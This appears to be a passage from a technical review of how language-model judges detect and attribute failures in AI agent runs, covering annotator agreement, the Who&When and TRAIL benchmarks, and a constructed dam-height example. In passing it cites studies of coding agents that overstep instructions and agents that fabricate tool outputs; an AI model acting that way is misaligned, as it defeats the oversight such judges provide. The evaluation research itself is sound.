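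| Category | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a needed tool | 0.89 | 0.78 | about 50% |
| Making up an output | 0.84 | 0.60 | about 28% |
| Ignoring a tool's result | 0.86 | 0.53 | about 18% |
| Using a tool unnecessarily | 0.95 | 0.23 | about 3% |

Unnecessary tool use has the highest raw agreement of any category but the lowest kappa. *ToolFailBench* attributes this to the category's rarity and advises reading kappa together with raw agreement. This helps when comparing categories, but the labels for unnecessary tool use are still unreliable. At these rates, when one annotator flags a case, another agrees only about one time in four.

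Scores can also be low because a category is hard to judge, not only because it is rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which examines coding agents that overstep their instructions, compared three judge models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 cases. The judges agreed well with the humans on whether an agent had read files properly, left its environment intact and avoided exhausting resources. They had difficulty judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking all its actions across a long log and working out their combined effect.

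Disagreements of the same kind appear in debates between language models. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked off-the-shelf models to label whole debates without any intermediate steps. The models could sometimes recognise broad categories, such as a failure to reach consensus, but did much worse on detailed ones, especially those that depend on whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake. Several MAST categories also depend on this. In the dam trace, the planner's failure to verify counts as a failure only because nobody caught the unit error before the end, so a judge has to read the whole run to establish it.

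*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, found that people also agreed more on some categories than others, and that failures which leave concrete artefacts are easier to judge. The study's judge is an agent that can run code and open the data files and logs from the run it assesses. It must support each problem it reports with evidence such as a line number, a file name or an exact value, and an automatic checker sends inadequate reports back. This design is more expensive than a single call with the trace in the prompt, but it can catch a fabricated result that looks fine in the final report.

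A judge close in design to MAST's did very well on short exchanges. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) gave a model the full exchange between three agents, definitions of five message types and a few human-labelled examples, then had it label each reply. On held-out samples, the model reached 92% accuracy and a kappa of 0.88. The exchanges had at most nine replies, each reply received exactly one label, and the labels described what a message contained, not whether something had gone wrong. Given this result, the general method of supplying definitions and examples is unlikely to explain the lower scores on failures. The length of the traces and the need to judge whether something went wrong are more likely explanations.

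### Scores when the experts disagree

The less experts agree with each other, the lower the maximum kappa a judge can reach with them. *AlphaDiana* (2026) gives the clearest comparison, because two people and a language model labelled the same 60 failed runs of reasoning agents, sampled from 4,566 runs, using a taxonomy of 17 error codes. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.47 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.55), and the model agreed with them at 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60).

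*AlphaDiana* pools all its categories, as the MAST validation does. The experts' share of "present" decisions also appears to be similar, since *AlphaDiana*'s scores imply about 15%. The two kappas are therefore more comparable than usual, and *AlphaDiana*'s 0.54 is well below MAST's 0.77. One likely reason is the human labels. *AlphaDiana* scored its model against two people who had worked separately, whereas the MAST experts had discussed and resolved their differences. A judge can't agree closely with both people if they disagree with each other. *AlphaDiana*'s judge agreed with one person on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, so its score also depended on which person was the reference.

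A majority vote among several experts makes the reference more dependable. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared its judge with the majority vote of four experts on four aspects of cooperation, using transcripts of agents that had to solve puzzles together. The judge's kappas were 0.71, 0.67, 0.73 and 0.51. The first aspect was whether the agents based what they told each other on confirmed facts, and the experts' agreement with one another on it was only 0.40.

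The judge's kappa of 0.71 with the expert majority is compatible with the much lower kappa of 0.40 between experts. Suppose the experts are equally good, err independently and find the aspect present in half of the transcripts. A kappa of 0.40 between any two of them then means that each is right about 82% of the time and the majority about 91% of the time. A judge that made no errors would have a kappa of about 0.82 with that majority. On these assumptions, the judge's 0.71 is close to the highest score possible with these labels and better than a single expert would achieve.

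A team can also raise its scores by dropping the categories on which people disagree. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) began with 18 categories of agent failure. Two rounds of human annotation agreed at a kappa of 0.66 overall, but only 12 categories reached 0.5 individually, and the team calibrated its judge only on those. This is a reasonable way to build a dependable judge, as long as readers don't assume its scores cover the other six. MAST has no comparable published breakdown, so users of its judge don't know which of its 14 categories need the same caution.

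A model can agree with a human annotator more than a second human does. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* used a model as a second reviewer. The model's kappa with the human annotator on the name of the failure was 0.72 for cases from the literature and 0.81 for cases from GitHub, while a second person reached 0.65 on the type of failure in the GitHub cases. The team treats the model's figures only as auxiliary evidence. These figures show that a model can closely follow one annotator's use of a taxonomy, but not that independent experts would accept its labels.

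Missed failures are harder to measure than wrong labels because someone has to notice that a label is absent. *MASIF* (2026) re-annotated 1,048 of the MAST traces, plus 780 others, for implicit failures, a category of its own that is not among MAST's 14. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went through each run step by step. Two people then audited 45 traces and found 21 failures that the judge had missed, in 11 of the traces. Only five of the 21 were found by both auditors, so there are probably others that neither noticed, and the judge's true sensitivity is probably lower than the audit suggests.

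### Agreement between judges and repeated runs

Without experts, teams often run several judges and treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. *BenchTrace* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate the same single-agent runs on six tasks. Their kappas for the failure category ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across the tasks, with an average of about 0.42. The comparison favoured agreement because it covered only failures that both models had identified as central to the run. Agreement was lowest on the text-adventure and grid-world tasks, which *BenchTrace* attributes to their more complex lists of categories. Human experts settled the remaining conflicts.

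Two judge models can assign different failure categories to the same one-sentence answer. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the final answers of multi-agent systems and the correct answers, but not the traces. In one case, the system had replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of an Indian state assembly. gpt-oss-120b classified this reply as an empty prediction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. Both labels are defensible under the same definitions, but the choice determines whether the developer sees a system that gives up too easily or one that gets its facts wrong.

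*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) concludes that agreement between judges overstates their reliability unless the models come from different lineages. The study compared several judges that had to name the faulty step in a run. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other much more often than with a second group of judges, and the two groups had opposite biases. One tended to blame early steps, and the other late steps or none. The study covered steps rather than failure categories, but models that share training data could plausibly interpret "task derailment" the same way too.

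The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. The *Harbor* team tuned its judge's prompt over 14 rounds. For failures caused by running out of time, the original definition of about 200 tokens gave a kappa of 0.48. When the team replaced it with a more elaborate instruction to put this category above the others, the judge never chose the category, and kappa fell to zero. The team also found that changes made to one definition at a time combined well, but changes to several at once did not. A developer who edits the MAST definitions or adds a fifteenth category cannot assume the published scores still apply.

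A judge that gives the same verdict each time it reads a trace is not necessarily accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations by Norman and colleagues in which language-model judges repeated their own verdicts with an agreement above 0.95 but were still systematically biased. Those evaluations did not concern MAST, but the same could easily happen on the dam trace. A judge that treats the planner's silent acceptance as a verification would give the same disputed label on every run, so taking the majority of ten runs would not change the answer.

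## Finding the responsible agent and the decisive step

Even when a judge correctly labels a failure as information withholding, the developer still has to find out which agent withheld what, and where in the log. Zhang and colleagues used Who&When to test whether a judge can also identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. In their main results, with GPT-4o, the best method for finding the agent was correct in 53.5% of failures. A different method was best for finding the step, but it was correct in only 14.2%, close to what a program would score without reading the logs.

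### The failed runs

The questions in Who&When come from GAIA and AssistantBench, which supply reference answers, so a run counts as failed when its final answer is wrong. Of the 184 failures, 126 come from the automatically assembled teams and 58 from Magentic-One (30 on GAIA questions and 28 on AssistantBench), so nearly a third of the dataset reflects the behavior of one system.

The assembled teams' logs (the "short logs" below) average 9 steps and Magentic-One's average 29, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). One log changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on the short logs and 1.7 points on Magentic-One's. Many of the differences in this section therefore amount to one or two logs.

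### Three ways of questioning the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures that differ in how much of the log the judge sees at once. A longer run on the question about the two dams illustrates each one.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Splits the task into two look-ups and a subtraction |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens a page about a town called Arden, notices the mix-up and leaves |
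| 3 | Searcher | Reports the Arden dam's height as 180 metres |
| 4 | Planner | Asks for the Bellmere dam |
| 5 | Searcher | Opens an alphabetical list of dams |
| 6 | Searcher | Finds Bellmere at 492 feet and reports "492" |
| 7 | Planner | Passes both figures to the coder |
| 8 | Coder | Writes a program that subtracts 180 from 492 |
| 9 | Coder | Runs it and returns 312 |
| 10 | Planner | Gives the user the answer, 312 metres |

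The decisive step is step 6, and the searcher is responsible.

*All-at-once* takes a single call:

1. Show the judge the question and the whole log.
2. Ask for the responsible agent, the number of the decisive step and a reason.

The judge has the outcome of the run, so it can work backwards from the absurd answer of 312 metres. The program does not select the step under discussion, so the judge has to get the step number right by itself.

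*Step-by-step* moves through the log in order:

1. Start with step 1.
2. Show the judge the question and the log up to the current step, and ask whether that step contains an error that would lead to a wrong solution.
3. If the judge answers yes, return the current step and its agent, and stop. If it answers no, move to the next step and ask again.

A correct verdict on the dam run takes six calls. The judge must answer no at each of the first five steps, including the harmless visit to the wrong page at step 2. At step 6 it must recognise that the missing unit will matter, although it has not yet seen the subtraction. If the judge never answers yes, the procedure ends without naming an agent.

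*Binary search* halves the log repeatedly:

1. Start with the whole log.
2. Show the judge the current stretch and ask which half contains the decisive mistake.
3. Keep that half and ask again, until one step remains.

Here a correct search narrows steps 1–10 to 6–10, then 6–8, then 6–7, then 6, which takes four calls. If the judge picks the wrong half in any call, later calls cannot correct it. The judge also loses context as the range shrinks. From the second call on, it no longer sees step 3, where the searcher gave the other height in metres, which was the best clue that 492 was in a different unit.

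The procedures differ greatly in how much text the judge reads, because the step-by-step procedure resends the earlier part of the log with every call. The table gives the total for each procedure, counted in steps.

| Procedure | Calls on the dam run | Steps read on the dam run | Steps read on a 130-step log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 1 | 10 | 130 |
| Step-by-step | 6 | 21 | up to 8,515 |
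| Binary search | 4 | 20 | about 260 |

Errors also build up differently. Suppose a step-by-step judge wrongly flags a harmless step with probability f and correctly flags the decisive step with probability h. If the decisive step is number d and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a correct result is

P = (1 − f)^(d − 1) × h

With a false-alarm rate (f) of 10% per step and a hit rate (h) of 80%, the step-by-step judge is right 47% of the time when the decisive step (d) is step 6, but only about 4% of the time when it is step 30. To be right half the time at step 30, the judge would need a false-alarm rate below 2% per step. Binary search needs far fewer decisions. If each decision is right 80% of the time, the search succeeds 41% of the time on a ten-step log (0.8⁴) and about 21% of the time on a 130-step log (0.8⁷), although the halves of a long log are probably harder to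 judge.

### GPT-4o's scores

Zhang and colleagues ran each procedure on both parts of the dataset, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent, next to the random baselines they published.

| Measure | Logs | Answer shown | Random | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Short | Yes | 29.1 | 54.3 | 35.2 | 44.1 |
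| Agent | Short | No | 29.1 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 30.1 |
| Agent | Magentic-One | Yes | 12.0 | 55.2 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| Agent | Magentic-One | No | 12.0 | 53.4 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| Agent | Average | | 20.6 | 53.5 | 32.1 | 40.5 |
| Step | Short | Yes | 19.1 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| Step | Short | No | 19.1 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 16.6 |
| Step | Magentic-One | Yes | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Step | Magentic-One | No | 4.2 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
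| Step | Average | | 11.6 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |

The 53.5% agent accuracy is the all-at-once average over the four settings, and the 14.2% step accuracy is the step-by-step average. No procedure achieved both. All-at-once found the right step only 8.7% of the time, and step-by-step found the right agent only 32.1% of the time. The averages give the 58 Magentic-One logs as much weight as the 126 short ones. Weighting by the number of logs raises step-by-step's 14.2% to about 16.5%.

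The agent result is about 33 points above its published chance baseline, and the step result is less than three points above its own. One agent-level score is below chance, since step-by-step without the answer got 26.0% on the short logs, where random guessing gets 29.1%. The published step-level baseline for the short logs, 19.1%, is too high, which makes several step-level scores there appear to be below chance. A random guess on a log of n steps is right with probability 1/n, so 19.1% would require logs of barely more than five steps, and these average nine. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recomputed the baseline as 12.0%. For Magentic-One they got the same 4.2% as Zhang and colleagues.

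With the corrected baseline, average chance for steps is about 8%, which makes the headline score of 14.2% look better. But Naagarajan and Streif also tested simple rules that are harder to beat than chance. Always naming the first step is right on 15.9% of the short logs, and always naming the last step is right on 12.1% of the Magentic-One logs. These average 14.0%, almost the same as the headline score. The rules work because the labels are not evenly spread over the logs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) also reports that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early.

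The comparison slightly overstates how well the rules perform, because Naagarajan and Streif picked the best of three for each part of the dataset after seeing the labels. When they chose the rule on one half of the logs and scored it on the other, it scored about two points lower. A developer could not use such a rule for debugging, because it gives the same answer whatever happened in the run. Still, the comparison shows that a step-level accuracy of 14% is little evidence that GPT-4o had traced the error. The best step-level score on the short logs, 25.5%, is about ten points above the always-first rule, but with 126 logs the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −1 to +19 points.

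The judges' agent-level scores are also less impressive when compared with those of a simple program. Naagarajan and Streif's program looks for error messages, retries, repeated text and drift from the task, picks the step with the most such signs, and names the agent acting there as responsible. On Magentic-One, it named the right agent in 65.5% of the logs, compared with 50.0% for a GPT-4o judge they ran on the same logs. On the short logs, it was right in 27.8%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4o. Much of the program's success on Magentic-One probably comes from the web-browsing agent, which runs into visible trouble most often and is also the agent the annotators most often blamed.

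### What changes the score

Showing the judge the correct answer helped some procedures much more than others. On the short logs, step-by-step's accuracy at finding the decisive step rose from 15.3% to 25.5%. Binary search's accuracy at finding the responsible agent rose by between about 14 and 16 points. All-at-once changed by about three points at most. On the Magentic-One logs, no procedure's count of correctly identified steps changed by more than one.

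Length had a stronger effect. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the Magentic-One logs by length, accuracy fell as the logs got longer, more steeply for steps than for agents, and step-level accuracy was near zero on the longest logs. The formula for the step-by-step method predicts this decline, because each added step is another chance for a false alarm. However, the groups are small and the scores were already low. At a success rate of 7%, a group of twelve logs would contain no correct answers about 42% of the time, even if length made no difference.

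The all-at-once method reached 43% on the Magentic-One logs with a tolerance of five steps, but a program that always named the middle step could do about as well. Its answer would cover 11 of the n positions in a log, and the average of 1/n on these logs is 4.2%, so it would be right on up to 46% of them if the labels were evenly spread. The true figure is a little lower because a few logs have fewer than 11 steps. Zhang and colleagues take the 43% as a sign that the judge can at least find the right region. A developer would welcome an 11-step window on a log of 100 steps, but a score that mixes logs of all lengths does not show whether the judge helps on long ones.

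The team also tested a hybrid method, which uses all-at-once to name the agent and then runs step-by-step only on that agent's turns. In the dam run, a judge that had correctly named the searcher would then examine only steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. That leaves fewer harmless steps to flag by mistake, though the visit to the wrong page is still one of them. The hybrid found the decisive step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 8.8% for the best single procedure. But it takes more compute than a single procedure, and always naming the last step would score almost exactly the same.

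Zhang and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Neither was accurate enough at the step level for practical use, and in some settings they did worse than simpler baselines. The researchers concluded on their project page that the difficulty goes beyond reasoning power or model size and exposes "fundamental limitations" in how language models find errors in long logs. Later experiments support a simpler explanation for part of the difficulty.

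### Step numbers in the prompt

Ma and colleagues re-ran the all-at-once procedure with GPT-4o. In 20.6% of the short logs and 13.8% of the Magentic-One logs, the judge named a step that did not exist, such as step 12 in a log of nine steps. The original prompt gave the messages in order but did not number them, so the judge had to count. Ma and colleagues then numbered the messages and repeated every run three times. All the prompts included the correct answer to the agents' task.

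| Prompt and model | Short: agent | Short: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, GPT-4o | 55.2 | 15.3 | 55.2 | 6.0 |
| With step numbers, GPT-4o | 58.7 | 40.5 | 52.3 | 20.7 |
| With numbers and annotators' guidance, GPT-4o | 57.4 | 35.5 | 59.2 | 23.6 |
| With numbers and annotators' guidance, GPT-5 | 62.4 | 45.8 | 59.2 | 23.6 |

Numbering the messages more than doubled step-level accuracy on the short logs and more than tripled it on Magentic-One. Agent-level accuracy barely changed, as would be expected if GPT-4o had often found the right message but miscounted its position. In the dam run, a judge that identified the missing unit but answered "step 5" would have been marked right on the agent and wrong on the step.

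This also suggests why step-by-step and binary search did better than all-at-once at the step level in the original experiments. In both, the program tracks the position, so the judge never has to count. When the steps are numbered, all-at-once beats the published step-level scores of both procedures on both kinds of log, and the judge reads far less than in step-by-step.

Ma and colleagues also gave the judge the human annotators' instructions so that it would apply the same criteria. The results were mixed, although they describe this as a further improvement. GPT-4o gained about three points on Magentic-One and lost five on the short logs, changes roughly the size of the variation between repeated runs.

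Naagarajan and Streif's GPT-4o judge, which was also given numbered logs but not the answer, found the decisive step in 30.2% of the short logs and 17.2% of the Magentic-One logs. Zhang and colleagues' all-at-once scores for GPT-4o, 12.5% and 5.3%, therefore understate what a 2024 model could do with a slightly better prompt.

Other details of the set-up also matter, especially for small models. Naagarajan and Streif used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, as the judge in the code that Zhang and colleagues released. Step-by-step scored only 4.0% on the short logs and 3.5% on Magentic-One, because the program registers an error only when the judge's reply opens with a set phrase. The small model often answered in another format, and the program counted those replies as finding no error. A low score from such a run reflects the model's ability to follow a format more than its ability to find errors.

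The best procedure also depends on the model. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) re-ran all three procedures without showing the models the answer, and averaged three runs, each on a random half of the logs. The table gives step-level accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Logs | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
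| GPT-4o | Short | 14.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | Magentic-One | 6.9 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Short | 17.5 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Magentic-One | 11.5 | 16.1 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Short | 7.4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Magentic-One | 5.7 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

GPT-4o's results roughly match the original ones. Binary search is the worst procedure for Qwen3.5-9B on the short logs, where it does far worse than random guessing, but the best for the DeepSeek model on Magentic-One. With about 29 Magentic-One logs in each run, some of these differences are probably noise, but the table does not support a general ranking of the procedures.

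### Scores of recent models

Zheng and colleagues published scores in October 2026 for five recent commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Their paper mainly studies the internal activity of small open models and includes the commercial models for comparison. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of logs if the test sets contained 63 short logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, about half of each part of the dataset. The table gives the number of correct answers under that assumption, with the percentages in brackets.

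| Model | Short: agent | Short: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 (62%) | 32 (51%) | 16 (57%) | 7 (25%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41 (65%) | 33 (52%) | 19 (68%) | 10 (36%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 36 (57%) | 27 (43%) | 19 (68%) | 8 (29%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 (62%) | 29 (46%) | 22 (79%) | 11 (39%) |
| Opus 5 | 42 (67%) | 32 (51%) | 23 (82%) | 10 (36%) |

These scores are much higher than those from 2025. The models find the decisive step in about half of the short logs and in a quarter to two fifths of the Magentic-One logs. Both rates are well above random guessing and above the rules that always pick the first or last step.

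The ranking among the five models means very little. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by one log in finding the decisive step on Magentic-One, and Terra leads Sol by one log on the short logs. Even the widest gap on the Magentic-One steps, 11 logs for Opus 4.8 against 7 for Sol, is uncertain. The 95% interval is about 24% to 58% for Opus 4.8's score of 39%, and about 13% to 43% for Sol's 25%. Comparing the models log by log would be more sensitive, since all five read the same runs, but Zheng and colleagues report only the totals.

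Zheng and colleagues call their method "direct prompting" without saying which of the three procedures it was. Their scores for the seven open models are identical to the step-by-step scores for the same models in a later table, which lists all-at-once scores separately. The commercial models therefore probably also went through the log step by step. Zheng and colleagues ran them through a software kit for running agents, made by the coding-tool company Cursor. They do not describe any instructions or tools that the kit may have added to the prompt.

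They also do not say whether the models saw the correct answer. That could matter a good deal on the short logs, where seeing the answer raised GPT-4o's score by about ten points with the same procedure. On Magentic-One, it made hardly any difference to GPT-4o's step-level scores, so the gains there are less likely to come from seeing the answer.

How much the models themselves have improved depends on which GPT-4o scores they are compared with. GPT-4o's original step-by-step scores were 15.3% to 25.5% on the short logs and 7.0% to 8.8% on Magentic-One, which would make the newer models at least 1.7 times as accurate on the short logs and about three to five times as accurate on Magentic-One. But GPT-4o reached 40.5% on the short logs and 20.7% on Magentic-One when Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and showed it the answer. The newer models score 2 to 12 points higher than that on the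 short logs and 4 to 19 points higher on Magentic-One. Neither comparison is exact because the procedures and test logs differ, but part of the apparent progress since 2025 probably comes from better prompting.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the table differently. They write that performance does not rise consistently with model size or capability, and that the commercial models only modestly outperform much smaller open ones on Magentic-One. The agent-level results partly support this. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters named the right agent in 61% of the Magentic-One logs, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The step-level results contradict it. The open models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, found the decisive step in 0% to 11% of those logs, and the weakest commercial model found it more than twice as often as the best open model.

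The test may also have been in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues publicly released Who&When, with its labels, in 2025, so the training data of later models may include the logs, the labels or papers that discuss individual cases. Zheng and colleagues do not report checking for this, and high scores cannot rule it out.

Newer test data gives some indirect evidence. Who&When Pro, published in July 2026, contains 12,326 failures. According to the description in *ReCast*, its makers took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that failed as a result. The dataset came out long after GPT-4.1 and o3, and probably too late to be in Sonnet 5's training data as well. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave all three models 311 logs from the dataset, in which an agent plays a text-based game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step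 in 58.8% of them, Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

So on logs that none of the three models is likely to have seen, Sonnet 5 did no better than two OpenAI models from early 2025. This is consistent with exposure explaining some of the newer models' gains on Who&When, but injected errors may also be so unlike natural ones that finding them doesn't depend on the skills that have improved. Xu and Gao did not run the three models on the original Who&When, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

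The scores on these logs are also hard to interpret. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that classifies each step from its wording alone, and it found the faulty step in all 311 logs, so the injected errors evidently leave traces in the wording. The language models did not seem to depend on these traces, since GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 kept their accuracy when another model paraphrased the faulty step. But their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points, to around 11% to 15%, when Xu and Gao removed the agent's written reasoning from the logs. A judge may therefore do much worse on a system that logs only its agents' actions than on one that also logs their reasoning.

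Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on Who&When, because some of the benchmark's labels appear to be wrong. Ma and colleagues reported seven such labels. If they are typical of Magentic-One, the highest possible step-level accuracy there is about 76%, roughly twice Opus 4.8's 39%. Specialised methods that add search, verification or training to the judge score in roughly the same range on Who&When as the recent models with plain prompts.

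For a developer, the gap between agent accuracy and step accuracy matters more than how the models rank. Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of the 28 Magentic-One logs but the right step in only 10. In the 13 logs where it got only the agent right, a developer following its answer would have checked the right agent's prompt but the wrong message in the log.

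## Finding and naming every error in long traces

Who&When requires a judge to name one agent and one step per run. A failed run often contains other mistakes that a developer also needs to know about to improve the system. TRAIL requires the judge to find every error and give its location and category. The prompt does not give the number of errors, and four of the 148 traces have none.

### Two sets of traces

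Only the GAIA traces come from a multi-agent system. In that system, a manager agent plans the research and delegates questions to a search agent, which can browse the web and inspect files (*What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, 2025). The SWE-bench traces come from a single agent that fixes software bugs by writing and running Python code. Deshpande and colleagues made this agent's work harder, for example by limiting the length of its output, so that it would make more errors.

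| | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 117 | 31 |
| Spans per trace | about 8 | about 33 |
| Errors per trace | about 5 | about 8 |
| Share of spans with an error | 39% | 19% |
| Average length in tokens | 287,000 | 617,000 |
| Longest trace in tokens | 7.5 million | 2.05 million |

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read. A GAIA trace has about 35,000 tokens per span, probably because the log stores the full input of every model call, which repeats the conversation so far.

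The prompt also has a rule for marking an error that occurs more than once. The judge should mark the first occurrence, except for needlessly repeated tool calls, where it should mark the last. The annotators did not always follow this rule. In one trace discussed in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, an agent called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments at four steps in a row, and the annotators marked all four. A judge that followed the prompt would mark only the first and miss the other three labels.

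### Scoring a list of errors

TRAIL scores judges on location accuracy, joint accuracy and category F1. For example, suppose each step of the original six-step dam trace is one span, the experts marked three errors and the judge reported four.

| Step | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2: opens the wrong page | Poor information retrieval | Poor information retrieval |
| 3: reports 180 metres | None | Hallucination |
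| 4: reports "492" without the unit | Tool output misinterpretation | Formatting error |
| 5: subtracts | None | Tool output misinterpretation |
| 6: accepts 312 | Task orchestration error | None |

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe how the official scoring program works.

Location accuracy is the share of the experts' error spans that the judge also marked, whatever category it chose. The experts marked steps 2, 4 and 6, and the judge found 2 and 4, so it scores 0.67. Joint accuracy is the share of the experts' labels for which the judge got both the span and the category right. Only step 2 qualifies, which gives 0.33. The program computes both scores for each trace and averages them over the traces.

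Category F1 ignores location. For each category, the program computes an F1 by comparing the traces in which the experts found it with those in which the judge did. It then averages these scores, weighting each by the number of traces in which the experts found the category. On this single trace, the judge gets an F1 of 1 for poor retrieval, 1 for misinterpretation and 0 for task orchestration, an average of 0.67. It gets full credit for misinterpretation although it put the error at step 5. The two categories that only the judge reported have no weight here, but in a larger set these false positives would lower the F1 of their categories.

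Both accuracies measure recall, so false entries don't lower them. A judge that reported every category at every span would score 100% on both, and only its category F1 would reflect the false entries. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* instead defines the two accuracies as precision, the share of the judge's entries that match the experts' labels. Under that definition, the judge in the earlier example would score 2 out of 4 for location and 1 out of 4 for joint accuracy, and it could raise both by reporting fewer errors.

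### The results of May 2025

Deshpande and colleagues gave eight models the whole trace in a single prompt and averaged three runs. The accuracies are in percent.

| Model | GAIA: F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 0.15 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 37.2 | 10.0 | 0.21 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
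| o3 | 0.30 | 53.5 | 9.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 20.4 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.22 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 0.14 | 4.0 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.19 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Deshpande and colleagues summarize these results by saying the best model reaches 11%. That figure averages Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on GAIA (18.3%) and SWE-bench (5.0%), so the 31 SWE-bench traces count as much as the 117 GAIA traces. Weighted by the number of traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro's joint accuracy is about 15.5%. Patronus AI lists the 11% next to 9.2% for o3 and 4.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but those two scores are for GAIA alone, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's joint accuracy is twice o3's. Two tables on the public leaderboard that Deshpande and colleagues set up show Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores under the name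 of Llama 4 Maverick.

Three models have no SWE-bench scores because the traces exceeded their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Larger windows have reduced this problem but not eliminated it. In 2026, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as single-prompt judges, and 6% to 8.5% of the GAIA traces and 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench traces were still too long.

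Scores also fell as traces got longer, as they did on Who&When. The correlation between input length and location accuracy was −0.38, or −0.51 on ranks. The correlations for joint accuracy and category F1 were weaker, between about −0.2 and −0.35. Length may not be the only cause, because a longer trace usually has more spans to choose from and more errors to find. A judge that lists about five errors for every trace will find a smaller share of the errors in a trace with eight than in a trace with five.

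Naagarajan and Streif tested GPT-4o on an easier version of the task, in which it had to find one reference step in each of 143 TRAIL traces. They gave it each step's name, status and attributes. GPT-4o never found the exact step and came within two steps on 18% of the traces. Always choosing the middle step was exactly right on 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the SWE-bench traces.

### Reasoning effort and difficult categories

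To test whether more reasoning helps, Deshpande and colleagues ran o3 on the GAIA traces at three settings.

| Reasoning effort | Category F1 | Location (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.264 | 33.1 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 0.277 | 37.3 | 10.4 |
| High | 0.296 | 53.5 | 9.2 |

The paper reports that all three of o3's scores fall as reasoning effort decreases, but joint accuracy is highest at medium effort. Going from medium to high effort raised location accuracy by 16 points but did not improve joint accuracy, which requires both the right location and the right category. At high effort, o3 may have listed more errors, which cannot lower location accuracy because that score ignores false entries.

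The models rarely found context handling failures, in which an agent forgets important information or loses track of the state of its work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.18 on this category, and nearly all the others scored 0.00. To find such an error, a judge has to compare a late step with something much earlier in the log. For example, if the planner in the dam trace had answered in feet because it forgot that the user wanted metres, its final message would look fine by itself.

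Most models also scored between 0.00 and 0.08 on detecting wrong tool choices and poor coordination of subtasks, the category closest to the failures of multi-agent systems. Exceptions include o3, which scored 0.53 on tool choice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.47 on coordination. Every model found some invented statements (F1 scores from 0.14 to 0.59), which are often visible in a single message.

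### Overall ratings of a trace

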